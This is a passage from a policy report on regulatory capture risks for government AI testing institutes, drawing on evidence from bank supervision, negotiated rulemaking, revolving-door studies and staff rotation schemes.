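The Fed has been changing its supervision quickly, in some ways that conflict with this evidence. In late October 2025 it published operating principles for supervisors for the first time, according to a speech by Bowman posted by the BIS. The principles tell staff to concentrate on material financial risks and to require banks to fix problems early. In February 2026 Bowman criticised matters requiring attention (MRAs) that concerned missing documents and attendance at committee meetings. By then the Fed was reviewing its outstanding MRAs and planned to turn the less important ones into non-binding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026).

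Bowman has a reasonable argument for this. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed with dozens of findings on file, and she concluded in a July speech that "more findings do not equal better supervision". In *Modernizing financial regulation*, she says that supervisors failed to act on the risks that mattered. The Fed is also rewriting the CAMELS system to replace subjective judgements with clearer measures, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight*. After Starling's findings, it began to require examination teams to send supervision leaders monthly reports on any matter where they are unsure whether to act. That rule targets the hesitation that both reviews described, since examiners can no longer keep a doubt to themselves indefinitely.

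Other changes look harder to defend. Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 per cent, although Agarwal and colleagues linked smaller supervisory resources to leniency, and Hirtle and colleagues linked fewer supervisory hours to more risk. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported the Fed's October 2026 announcement that it would reorganise supervision into five regions with one leader each and planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. A single leader per region could make it clearer who decides, but higher thresholds would leave more banks under lighter rules, as Silicon Valley Bank was while it tripled in size. The overhaul is too recent for anyone to have measured its results.

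The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* describes a February 2026 letter in which several Democratic senators asked Bowman about press reports that she had pressured examiners or removed them from their roles after bank executives complained to her. They also asked how each complaint had reached her. If the reports are right, bankers influenced supervision by complaining to the examiners' boss rather than by winning over the examiners in their buildings. That would come much closer than Segarra's case to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because it would include a request by the industry and an official's response to it. So far, the public has only the reports and the senators' questions to go on.

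### What carries over to AI testing

The study of alternating examiners fits CAISI best. CAISI tests American developers and also looks after their interests, much as a state regulator supervises local banks while worrying about the local economy. It also has a small budget. These are the two causes of leniency that Agarwal and colleagues identified, and neither depends on a company asking for lenient treatment.

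UK AISI is in some ways more like the federal examiner. It has more staff and money, and most of the companies it tests are based abroad, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the British government also cares about the companies' success. If the parallel holds, UK AISI should report more faults than CAISI does in the same models. The 2026 system cards credit no findings to CAISI, which fits that prediction. But the two institutes don't take turns on a fixed schedule, and they may receive different versions of a model at different times. Nobody can yet tell how much of any difference in their findings comes from strictness rather than skill, staffing or access.

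The office closures and the figures on supervisors' hours are a good argument against limiting AI testers' contact with developers. Testers who see a model early and talk to its engineers every week will probably find more than testers who see only the finished model. For an AI safety institute, though, the benefit is likely to be smaller than in banking. Nearby bank supervisors made banks recognise losses sooner, limited payouts and gave advice. The first two rest on legal authority, and only the advice has a counterpart in AI.

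The OTS is the most worrying parallel. It depended on firms that had chosen it and could switch to another supervisor, and developers can leave a voluntary agreement even more easily. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Granja and Leuz showed that the OTS was more lenient than its successors but did not test why. None of the other studies covers firms that could send their examiners away. Banking therefore provides little evidence of how strongly the fear of losing access affects an AI tester, which is the probability p in the earlier model of publication and silence.

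The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank suggests a different danger, that testers may report a flaw and then fail to get it fixed. Bank examiners let warnings pile up although they could have issued binding orders. An AI safety institute has fewer ways to press for a fix, and the public doesn't know how many of its findings remain open. The number of open findings at Silicon Valley Bank became public only after it collapsed.

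Researchers could measure leniency in banking because supervisors had recorded ratings and working hours in a consistent form for years, and because the agencies let economists, many of them agency employees, analyse confidential records. The published agreements between governments and AI developers do not provide for similar record-keeping or research access.

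## Does private bargaining make better rules? Evidence from negotiated rulemaking

Bank examiners apply existing rules, but the terms of AI testing are still being settled, largely in private talks between governments and developers, as with the framework of August 2026. American agencies have long consulted industries before writing rules for them. Sometimes a committee that includes the industry's critics drafts the rule in public, and sometimes officials talk to whoever contacts them. Researchers have studied both methods, with very different results.

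### How the procedure works

An American agency normally writes a rule by "notice and comment". It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, invites anyone to comment, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. By the early 1980s many practitioners thought this process encouraged companies and campaigners to take extreme positions and use information defensively. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* traces negotiated rulemaking to that dissatisfaction. In 1982 Philip Harter, an expert in administrative law, proposed that the affected parties negotiate the draft face to face. The Federal Aviation Administration was the first to try this, in 1983, for a rule on flight times. Congress endorsed the idea in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the act permanent in 1996.

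Under the act, an agency first announces in the Federal Register that it intends to form a committee. Anyone the rule might significantly affect can apply for a seat. The agency chooses representatives of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and other affected organisations, and adds its own staff. The committee meets in public, so applicants the agency turns down can still watch. The members bargain towards consensus, which means unanimity unless they all agree to accept something less. If they succeed, the agency typically publishes their text as its proposed rule.

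Then the ordinary process begins. Anyone can comment, the agency can change the text, and an unhappy party can sue. Judges must give a negotiated rule no more deference than any other.

A process close to negotiated rulemaking produced a deal on air quality at the Grand Canyon. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power station in Arizona cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the groups and the plant's owners agreed on 90 per cent averaged over a full year, a more lenient way of measuring the cut, and the EPA adopted the deal. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant and had taken no part in the talks then sued because they expected higher bills, but they lost.

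The formal procedure remained rare. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that federal agencies had completed 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, or 0.07 per cent of all final rules issued since 1983. The EPA had produced 12 of them, more than any other agency, so most of the research concerns the EPA.

### The dispute over time and lawsuits

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised quicker rules and fewer lawsuits. An early study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong seemed to confirm that the rules were quicker. Four negotiated EPA rules had taken an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 days for the agency's substantial rules in general.

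Coglianese found that the EPA's 12 completed negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days, only about three months less than ordinary rules. Even that difference may come from how he measured. He counted from the agency's announcement that it would negotiate, whereas Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the agency's internal management system. For the four rules that both studies timed, his method gave an average 131 days shorter than theirs. If the same gap applied to all 12, negotiated rules would have been slightly slower than ordinary ones.

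More surprisingly, Coglianese found from court records that negotiated rules were challenged more often than EPA rules in general. Opponents had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, compared with 26 per cent of the rules the EPA issued between 1987 and 1991 and 35 per cent of significant rules under two major environmental statutes. Officials, judges and scholars had repeated for years that 80 per cent of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and learned from EPA staff that it was not based on any systematic analysis.

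Twelve rules are a very small sample. If each had faced the ordinary 35 per cent chance of a lawsuit, six or more would have gone to court about one time in five, so the figures can't show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that negotiation prevents them. If negotiation had halved the ordinary rate, six or more of the rules would have gone to court only about one time in a hundred.

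Harter attacked these findings in "Fear of Commitment: An Affliction of Adolescents" (1997), published in the same issue of the *Duke Law Journal* as Coglianese's paper. Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000) reports that he argued three years later that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. After correcting for these, Harter put the time saved at about 32 per cent.

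With so few rules, the average depends heavily on which cases are included. The EPA's standards for protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, and the committee never reached full consensus because one party walked out. Leaving out that rule cuts the EPA's average from 1,013 days to 876. But a fair test has to count the negotiations that go badly, since an agency can't know in advance which ones will. On the dates, Coglianese replied that he never started counting before an agency announced that it would negotiate, and that Harter had misread his method.

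Harter also argued that none of the lawsuits concerned a rule that matched the committee's agreement. That would put the blame on the EPA's later changes, or on parts of the rules the committee had never discussed. This is a fair account of some cases, such as the American Water Works Association's suit over a monitoring procedure that it said had first appeared in the final rule.

It does not fit the rule on wood furniture coatings. Environmental groups feared that furniture makers would replace the banned chemicals with others just as bad, so the committee agreed to list further chemicals "of potential concern". Furniture makers did not use those chemicals, so they gave up little by agreeing. Three chemical industry associations that had no seat on the committee then sued over the list. The parties had settled their differences partly at the expense of companies the committee did not include.

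### What the participants thought

Speed and lawsuits are narrow tests of a rule. Kerwin and Laura Langbein therefore interviewed about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 in six ordinary EPA rules matched for subject, complexity and level of disagreement. They asked both groups the same questions and did not ask anyone to compare the two procedures.

Freeman and Langbein report that participants in negotiated rules were more satisfied with the process and the result, even after allowing for their affiliation and for how much the rule benefited their own organisation. Sixty-two per cent mentioned gaining new technical information, a better grasp of the issue or a better understanding of other parties' positions, against 17 per cent in ordinary rulemaking. Nearly a fifth of participants in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing, compared with none in the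 negotiated group. The most common source of learning was other participants, mentioned nearly four times as often as the EPA.

Of those interviewed about negotiated rulemaking, 48 per cent thought some party had disproportionate influence, compared with 44 per cent of those interviewed about the ordinary process. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation at worst allows partial capture, and no more than ordinary rulemaking does. They think opponents should now have to explain when agencies ought not to negotiate rules.

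The same interviews show that taking part benefited some groups more than others. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation, while environmental groups spent far less but committed about half of their available resources. Forty-one per cent of environmental participants thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, against 8 per cent of general business participants. Some participants also suspected others of withholding information. Freeman and Langbein found similar disadvantages in ordinary rulemaking, so they don't blame the committees for them, but bargaining in public evidently did not remove them.

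Withholding information could also work against industry. An EPA official told Coglianese that during talks on leaks from chemical plants, he had known the companies were overlooking a problem with the compressor rules. The companies later noticed the problem, sued, and got the rule changed.

The survey's main limit is that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a rule serves people outside the negotiation. A question about disproportionate influence would detect one party dominating the others, but it would miss a deal that suited every committee member at an outsider's expense, like the one on furniture coatings. Langbein was also assessing her own research, although she and her coauthor do report the results that were bad for negotiation.

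The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate. Participants named compliance and implementation issues in 58 per cent of interviews about negotiated rules, compared with 39 per cent for ordinary rules. People in ordinary rulemaking more often named the standard itself, such as how strict it should be. The good reviews therefore come disproportionately from talks about how to carry out a policy, and are weaker evidence about bargaining over how much protection the public should get.

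### Funk's objection

The legal scholar William Funk thought that even a successful negotiation could do harm. His example was the EPA's 1988 rule on pollution from wood-burning stoves, which a committee had negotiated. According to Coglianese, Funk argued in 1987 that negotiation tends to subvert an agency's search for the public interest. He returned to the subject in the Duke Law Journal issue, in an article whose title includes the phrase "the Subversion of the Public Interest".

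The argument depends on what counts as a good rule. A statute gives an agency a purpose, and the agency is supposed to work out which rule best serves it. On a committee, the agency becomes one negotiator among several, and a good rule becomes one that everybody present can accept. That rule may also be the one that best serves the statute. If it isn't, the usual remedy is a lawsuit by somebody who cares about the statute, but the people best placed to sue have just agreed to the deal. Coglianese found no legal challenge to the wood-stove rule, which makes it a success at avoiding litigation, but if Funk's objection is right, the absence of a lawsuit is little evidence that the rule served the statute's purpose.

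Defenders reply that Congress controls the agency's budget and senior appointments, and that a negotiated draft must still go through public comment. They add that agencies have always bargained informally with the parties, so a committee only makes that bargaining public.

When the survey's interviewers asked what had counted as a consensus, 45 per cent of the participants in ordinary rulemaking answered "what EPA wanted", and nobody in negotiated rulemaking gave that answer. Freeman and Langbein take this to show that the committees really did reach agreement, but Funk could take it as a sign that the agency had stopped deciding. His reading looks too strong given the other answers. Participants named the EPA as the party with too much influence in 25 per cent of answers about negotiated rules and 32 per cent of those about ordinary ones, a fairly small difference.

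Funk's objection may apply more strongly to AI testing than to wood stoves, because AI safety institutes have no statute like the one a court could compare with the EPA's rule.

### Talks before a rule is proposed

Most bargaining over American rules happens without a committee, in calls, letters and meetings before the agency publishes its proposal. By the time it does, officials have usually settled much of the substance. The law doesn't require agencies to disclose most of these contacts, so for a long time nobody knew how many there were or who made them.

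Wendy Wagner, whose work on information capture Kwak drew on, and two colleagues counted informal contacts for one group of rules. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Before each proposal, the EPA had an average of 84 informal communications with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups, a ratio of about 120 to 1. Because the average for public interest groups was below one, they must have had no informal communication with the EPA before at least three in ten of the proposals.

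These figures measure contacts and do not show whether any led to favours. The EPA needed data from the factories to set sensible limits, and some of the 84 communications probably only supplied it. A public interest group with few staff might also sensibly save its effort for the comment period or the courts. But Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that judges reviewed only 8 per cent of the same 90 rules. Coglianese's much higher figures are for lawsuits filed, and he found that only 29 per cent of challenges to EPA rules reached a decision by a panel of judges. Most of the rest were settled or withdrawn, often after further talks with the agency.

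Kimberly Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) does something similar for finance. It examines the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that stops banks with insured deposits from making certain risky trades for their own profit. Regulators disclosed far more than usual about their work on Dodd-Frank, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, so Krawiec could read the agencies' meeting logs and about 8,000 letters they received before proposing a rule.

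The public sent most of the letters. More than 7,000 were form letters or lightly edited versions of them, according to *Duke Law School's Kim Krawiec and the Sausage Making of Financial Reform* by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. Officials can see from a form letter that its sender is angry, but it can't help them decide where ordinary trading ends and a forbidden bet begins. The banks could explain the difference in person. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* counted at least 111 meetings between regulators and Wall Street groups by the time of the final rule, and 18 with groups that favoured reform.

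A review on Jotwell, where law professors recommend new scholarship, placed Krawiec's article in a growing body of research that finds ordinary rulemaking biased towards regulated firms. The Volcker Rule also shows that the number of meetings can be a poor predictor of the outcome. The Nation, usually critical of the banks, thought that the outnumbered reformers had made a real difference and that the rule would improve banking if regulators enforced it properly. Eighteen meetings may have been enough for a few well-prepared people to make their case, but an average of 0.7 communications, most of them perhaps phone calls, leaves much less room for that.

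### Safeguards that the AI agreements lack

The agreements between AI safety institutes and developers differ from both kinds of rulemaking. The table compares all three on the safeguards that supporters of negotiated rulemaking usually cite. The last column covers only what the governments have published.

| Safeguard | Negotiated rulemaking | Informal talks before an ordinary rule | Agreements with AI developers |
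|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice before talks begin | Yes, in the Federal Register | Not usually | No. Britain published its memoranda once they were agreed, and the US published summaries |
| Balanced membership | Yes. Anyone significantly affected can apply for a seat | No | No. The parties are a government and one company |
| Open meetings | Yes | No | No |
| Public comment on the draft | Yes | Yes, once the agency publishes a proposal | No |
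| Court review | Yes, on the same terms as other rules | Yes | None provided for. The British memoranda are not legally binding |

The AI agreements have fewer safeguards than even the informal talks that Wagner and Krawiec studied. Those talks led to a published proposal, which outsiders could criticize in comments and then challenge in court. Outsiders have no draft of CAISI's model-testing terms to comment on.

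One weakness of the comparison with negotiated rulemaking is that these agreements are not rules. They don't limit what a third company may emit or how it may trade, and nobody asks for public comment on an ordinary research partnership. This objection holds as long as the agreements cover only access and joint research. It is weaker for the August 2026 framework, which defines the models that the government will examine, and it would fail if customers or regulators came to rely on the results of those examinations.

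The favourable evidence on negotiated rulemaking does not support private agreements on AI. Participants in the EPA's committees learned mainly from one another, and a negotiation between one government and one company has no other participants to learn from. The committees produced no more perceived undue influence than ordinary rulemaking, but environmental groups had seats on them. Nobody has tested which safeguard mattered most, because the negotiated rules in the study had all of them at once. The balanced committee, a version of what theorists call tripartism, is the most likely candidate because participants learned there.

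Copying the procedure has limits too. Even the quickest negotiated rule, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, and the average for all agencies was 835 days. A developer that plans to launch in a few weeks can't wait that long, and an open meeting would be a poor place to discuss an unfixed flaw.

But the terms of testing change far less often than the models do. A committee could settle once how early an institute should receive a model, who may edit a report and when the public should see it. These are questions of implementation, which the EPA's committees handled most often, and they involve few secrets. Each test could then go ahead privately and at its usual speed under terms that outsiders had helped to write. The smaller groups would probably need money to take part. At the EPA, 13 per cent of the participants Kerwin and Langbein interviewed said the agency had given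 them money.

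## Staff who move between government and industry, and rotation as a safeguard

Officials who negotiate the terms of AI testing have often worked for the developers, and some later go to work for them. Critics call this movement the revolving door. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company has never mentioned a job. But the movement also brings the institutes people who know how to test frontier models, which few people have learned to do outside the developers.

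### Who has moved

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led a research team at each company. In *Reflections on AISI* he says that working in government changed his mind. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had better access to the strongest models. He now calls that "a bad take", blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders", and thinks that groupthink helps confine the companies' safety work to a fairly narrow range of strategies. This is close to what Kwak meant by cultural capture, except that Irving brought the assumptions with him into government, and they faded after he left the industry. His colleagues may or may not have changed in the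 same way.

Neither Irving nor Jade Leung moved from the institute to a developer. In 2026 Irving announced that he would leave, for family reasons, to found a nonprofit that researches alignment. Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

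Two leading figures from the American institute have moved to industry. One was Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, who oversaw the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's profile *Elizabeth Kelly*. No published evidence shows that she favoured either company as director. Having worked for a developer can also count against a candidate for a government post, as it reportedly did for Collin Burns when the White House dropped him as CAISI's director.

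The second case is more unusual because the official kept his government post. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later became head of AI safety at the American institute, where he worked on evaluations of frontier models. The U.S. Commerce Department announced his appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his CAISI work in the past tense, but the foundation describes him as a current senior adviser there.

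Financial News (2026) reported that the appointment fuelled suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was not an endorsement. These statements fit the suspicion badly, because an official who wanted to please a future employer would be unlikely to make them. Christiano also wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while most government test results stay private.

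While he remains a government adviser, Christiano will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. American criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect an organisation they serve as a director, so his promise to avoid OpenAI matters adds little. Staying out of evaluations also prevents him from judging OpenAI's rivals, but it deprives CAISI of an experienced evaluator for the central part of its work.

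### The Clifford case

Matt Clifford's case shows how the British government handles a conflict of interest in AI, though he was never a tester. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he joined Anthropic at the start of September 2026 to manage its dealings with governments outside North America, and that he planned to remain ARIA's chair.

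On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked:

- what safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence;
- what assessment officials had made before they agreed to the arrangement;
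- what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking out of ARIA, deliberately or not;
- whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that the person stays out of particular decisions.

Clifford decided to resign two days later. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah called the decision right but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

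McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied for the government on 18 September that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and had assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that information from ARIA would not reach the company. After his resignation they kept him on until 6 November under more conditions. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

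The letter describes the August assessment but does not include it, so the committee cannot check the reasoning. The letter also does not answer the fourth question. In August officials thought recusal, confidentiality and continued review would be enough for him to carry on as chair. In September they wanted more for a two-month handover, although the only obvious change was that MPs and the press now knew. McDonald has asked his officials to consider stronger conflict-of-interest procedures, which suggests he saw a problem too.

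Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, objected that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. The worry for UK AISI is slightly different. Clifford knows the ministers well and now represents a company whose models the institute tests, so he can take a complaint to them without meeting a tester. The conditions in the letter cover his conduct at ARIA, not his conversations with ministers on Anthropic's behalf, though rules attached to his earlier post as an adviser may cover those conversations.

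### Favours or toughness

There are two main theories of how the hope of a private job affects an official. The "quid pro quo" theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The rival theory is that firms pay for expertise, so an ambitious official has reason to be tough, or to favour complicated rules that only insiders understand. Economists call a version of this "regulatory schooling". According to Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), some commentators take the more relaxed view that the prospect of a good job later simply helps agencies attract able people.

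The best evidence for quid pro quo comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Supervisors must approve a junior examiner's decisions but usually approve them with little scrutiny.

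Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They linked more than a million applications to the examiner who handled each one and to the firm that later hired that examiner. They could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, which rules out the possibility that law firms just hire generous examiners. The patent office allocates applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick easy cases from a favourite firm.

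A firm might still hire an examiner because it got on well with that examiner, and the leniency might have come from the same liking. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that examiners were courting employers in general:

- Examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists explain that they left out firms that ever hired the examiner.
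- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such habit.

The leniency also lowered the quality of the patents. Later inventors cited a patent 21 to 27 per cent less often if its examiner had gone on to join the firm that filed it. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that this does not imply an explicit bargain, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, even this evidence does not establish capture, because it does not show intent on the part of the law firms.

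Bank regulators seem to behave differently. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the CVs of about 34,000 current and former American bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. More regulators moved to the private sector when their agency was taking strict action against banks, such as ordering them to stop unsafe practices. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have moved at those times. More people also joined the agencies in those periods, as one would expect if staff came to learn the new rules and then sold that knowledge.

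Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve". They counted movements across whole agencies and states, so they could not see whether a particular examiner had spared a particular bank. The pattern could also arise because banks in trouble with their regulators need people who understand regulators, and will hire them whether they were strict or not.

Law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, hire its harsher prosecutors, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary of deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015). This supports the view that toughness makes officials more attractive to private employers. But Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the result does not concern how a lawyer treated any particular defendant, and their own study found bias in how officials treated particular firms.

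The findings are compatible if an official can be strict in general and still make an exception for one firm. For example, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, credit rating analysts gave somewhat higher ratings to companies that later employed them, and another study found a similar bias among analysts who were nevertheless more accurate overall. Timing may also matter. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which Federal Communications Commission members who later joined the industry voted more often in its favour during their last year in office.

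### What the theories predict for AI testers

Patent examiners have hundreds of law firms to choose from as future employers, so researchers could compare the firms an examiner tried to win favor with to those the examiner ignored. An AI tester has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to choose from and may test all of them. If testers were lenient toward prospective employers, they might be lenient toward every developer, and comparing companies would not reveal it.

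Other differences make capture less likely among testers. An examiner makes thousands of decisions alone and with little supervision, whereas several people usually work on one model evaluation and their colleagues can repeat the tests. Developers also want to hire people who can break their models, so finding a serious flaw improves a tester's job prospects, much as a strong record in court does for an SEC lawyer.

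But a tester can advertise that skill in a confidential report to the company. The developer learns how good the tester is and fixes the flaw without embarrassment. The hope of a job could therefore make testers keen to find flaws but slow to publicise them. UK AISI has privately reported many vulnerabilities, but this is little evidence of whether that is happening, because the theory predicts many private reports either way. UK AISI's study of Mythos 5 is better evidence against it, since the researchers published findings that reflected badly on a leading employer in their field.

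### Evidence on rotation

Besides the problem of job prospects, daily contact with a firm may make officials deferential, as Beim's report on the New York Fed suggested. Rotation addresses that contact directly by moving officials off a firm after a fixed period.

The economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory bribery game published in 2004. One player, acting as a firm, could send money to another, acting as an official, who could then make a decision that favoured the firm and wasted resources overall. Neither player could enforce a bargain, so bribery depended on trust. Some pairs stayed together throughout, while Abbink reshuffled the others after every round. Reshuffling cut bribes by almost half and wasteful decisions due to bribery by about two-thirds. The experiment isolates this benefit of rotation well, but it leaves out the main drawback, which is that new staff must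 learn about the firm. It also used money as the bribe, while AI testers are more likely to want goodwill.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied auditing in China, where the partners who sign a company's audit must hand the client over after five years. Using unusual data on the corrections auditors demanded before companies published their accounts, they found more corrections in a partner's last year before a compulsory handover and in the successor's first year. The successor's corrections suggest that a new partner catches mistakes. The final-year corrections are more useful for AI testing, because they suggest that people become more careful when they know someone else will soon inspect their work. The study does not prove that the accounts improved enough to justify the disruption, and the successor must be able to read the old files.

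The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, has long had resident inspectors who work at a plant every day and live nearby, but it has limited their stay at any one plant to seven years. This is a sensible compromise, but it provides little evidence about whether such limits work, because the commission applied the rule across its plants and left no similar plants without it for comparison.

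A case at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can go wrong without such safeguards. In 2006 and 2007, Southwest Airlines flew 46 planes on nearly 60,000 flights without required inspections for fuselage cracks. When the airline reported the lapse, the FAA supervisor responsible for its maintenance let the planes keep flying. He had previously worked at the FAA with the airline's manager for compliance with FAA rules. Two FAA inspectors reported the matter, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

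The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA rotate its supervisory inspectors. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have limited the senior maintenance inspector for each airline to five years in the post, but the Senate did not pass it. Congress later adopted a different rule, which for two years bars former inspectors from representing an airline they oversaw in dealings with the FAA. The inspectors who reported the problem had been in contact with the same airline as their supervisor, so contact alone did not stop them from speaking up. The case suggests that rotation matters most for the person who can overrule the others.

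### Thirty testers and six developers

Rotation is difficult for a small organisation. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose an institute has 30 technical staff, tests six developers' models, and lets nobody work on the same developer for more than three years. If each developer gets a team of five, with one specialist each in hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and alignment, the institute has no spare specialist in any field.

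In a steady state, a third of the staff, or 10 people, must move to a different developer each year. When one team's biologist reaches the limit, only a biologist from another team can replace them, so at least two teams lose their biologist at once. If each newcomer needs six months to learn a developer's systems, documents and people, 10 moves take up five person-years, a sixth of the institute's annual capacity. The average specialist has worked on their current developer for only 18 months.

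Recusal makes the shortage worse. If two of the six biologists used to work for the same developer and have to stay away from its models, only four can test them. Many institutes would also organise the work by subject, with one biology team testing every company's models. Under a strict three-year rule, a biologist who had tested all six developers' models would reach the limit for all of them at the same time and have no models left to test.

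The calculation overstates the loss in some respects. Staff who rotate between developers stay at the institute and keep their general skills. Developers also replace their models every few months, so part of what a specialist knows after three years is out of date.

Many staff would leave before reaching the limit anyway. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated regulators left sooner, and more left when the economy was doing well. If AI testers behave the same way during the present boom, institutes will already have high turnover, and some staff will leave for the companies they test.

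Rotating only the team leaders would take much less staff time. With six leaders and a three-year limit, two would move each year, which would use one person-year. This would deal with the problem the FAA had at Southwest, and the rest of each team could teach the new leader. A larger institute, with 100 technical staff, would have about three specialists per field for each developer, so one could move while two stayed.

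### Cooling-off periods, recusal and shares

Rotation does not address the conflict of interest that arises when an official hopes to take an industry job soon. Governments have other rules for that, and for officials' existing financial interests.

| Safeguard | Rule or case | Weakness in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined | A tester who has worked on all six developers would be shut out of most of the field |
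| Ban on representing a firm | Former FAA inspectors may not represent an airline they oversaw before the FAA for two years | The hope of a job remains |
| Recusal | Christiano at CAISI, Clifford at ARIA | Covers known ties, not hoped-for jobs, and removes scarce experts |
| Limits on shares | Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff may not own shares in certain nuclear companies | Former employees of a developer may hold shares that are hard to sell |

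Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Amit Seru, who had found no sign of favours among bank regulators, doubted that the revolving door was the main reason regulation fails. Tabakovic and Wollmann did find favouritism, but they caution that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods. Such rules may deter talented people from joining an agency, and examiners may work harder when they hope for a better job. The researchers could not tell from their data whether the benefits of cooling-off periods would outweigh these drawbacks.

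The caution applies even more to AI testing, where the institutes compete with developers for the same few people. Having to wait a year before taking any job with a developer would be a heavy burden for a young researcher, and the institutes need those researchers more than they need a guarantee against a bias that nobody has yet measured among them. A ban on representing a developer they had tested would burden recruits much less. It would have allowed Kelly to join Anthropic but barred her for a time from negotiating with her old colleagues on its behalf.

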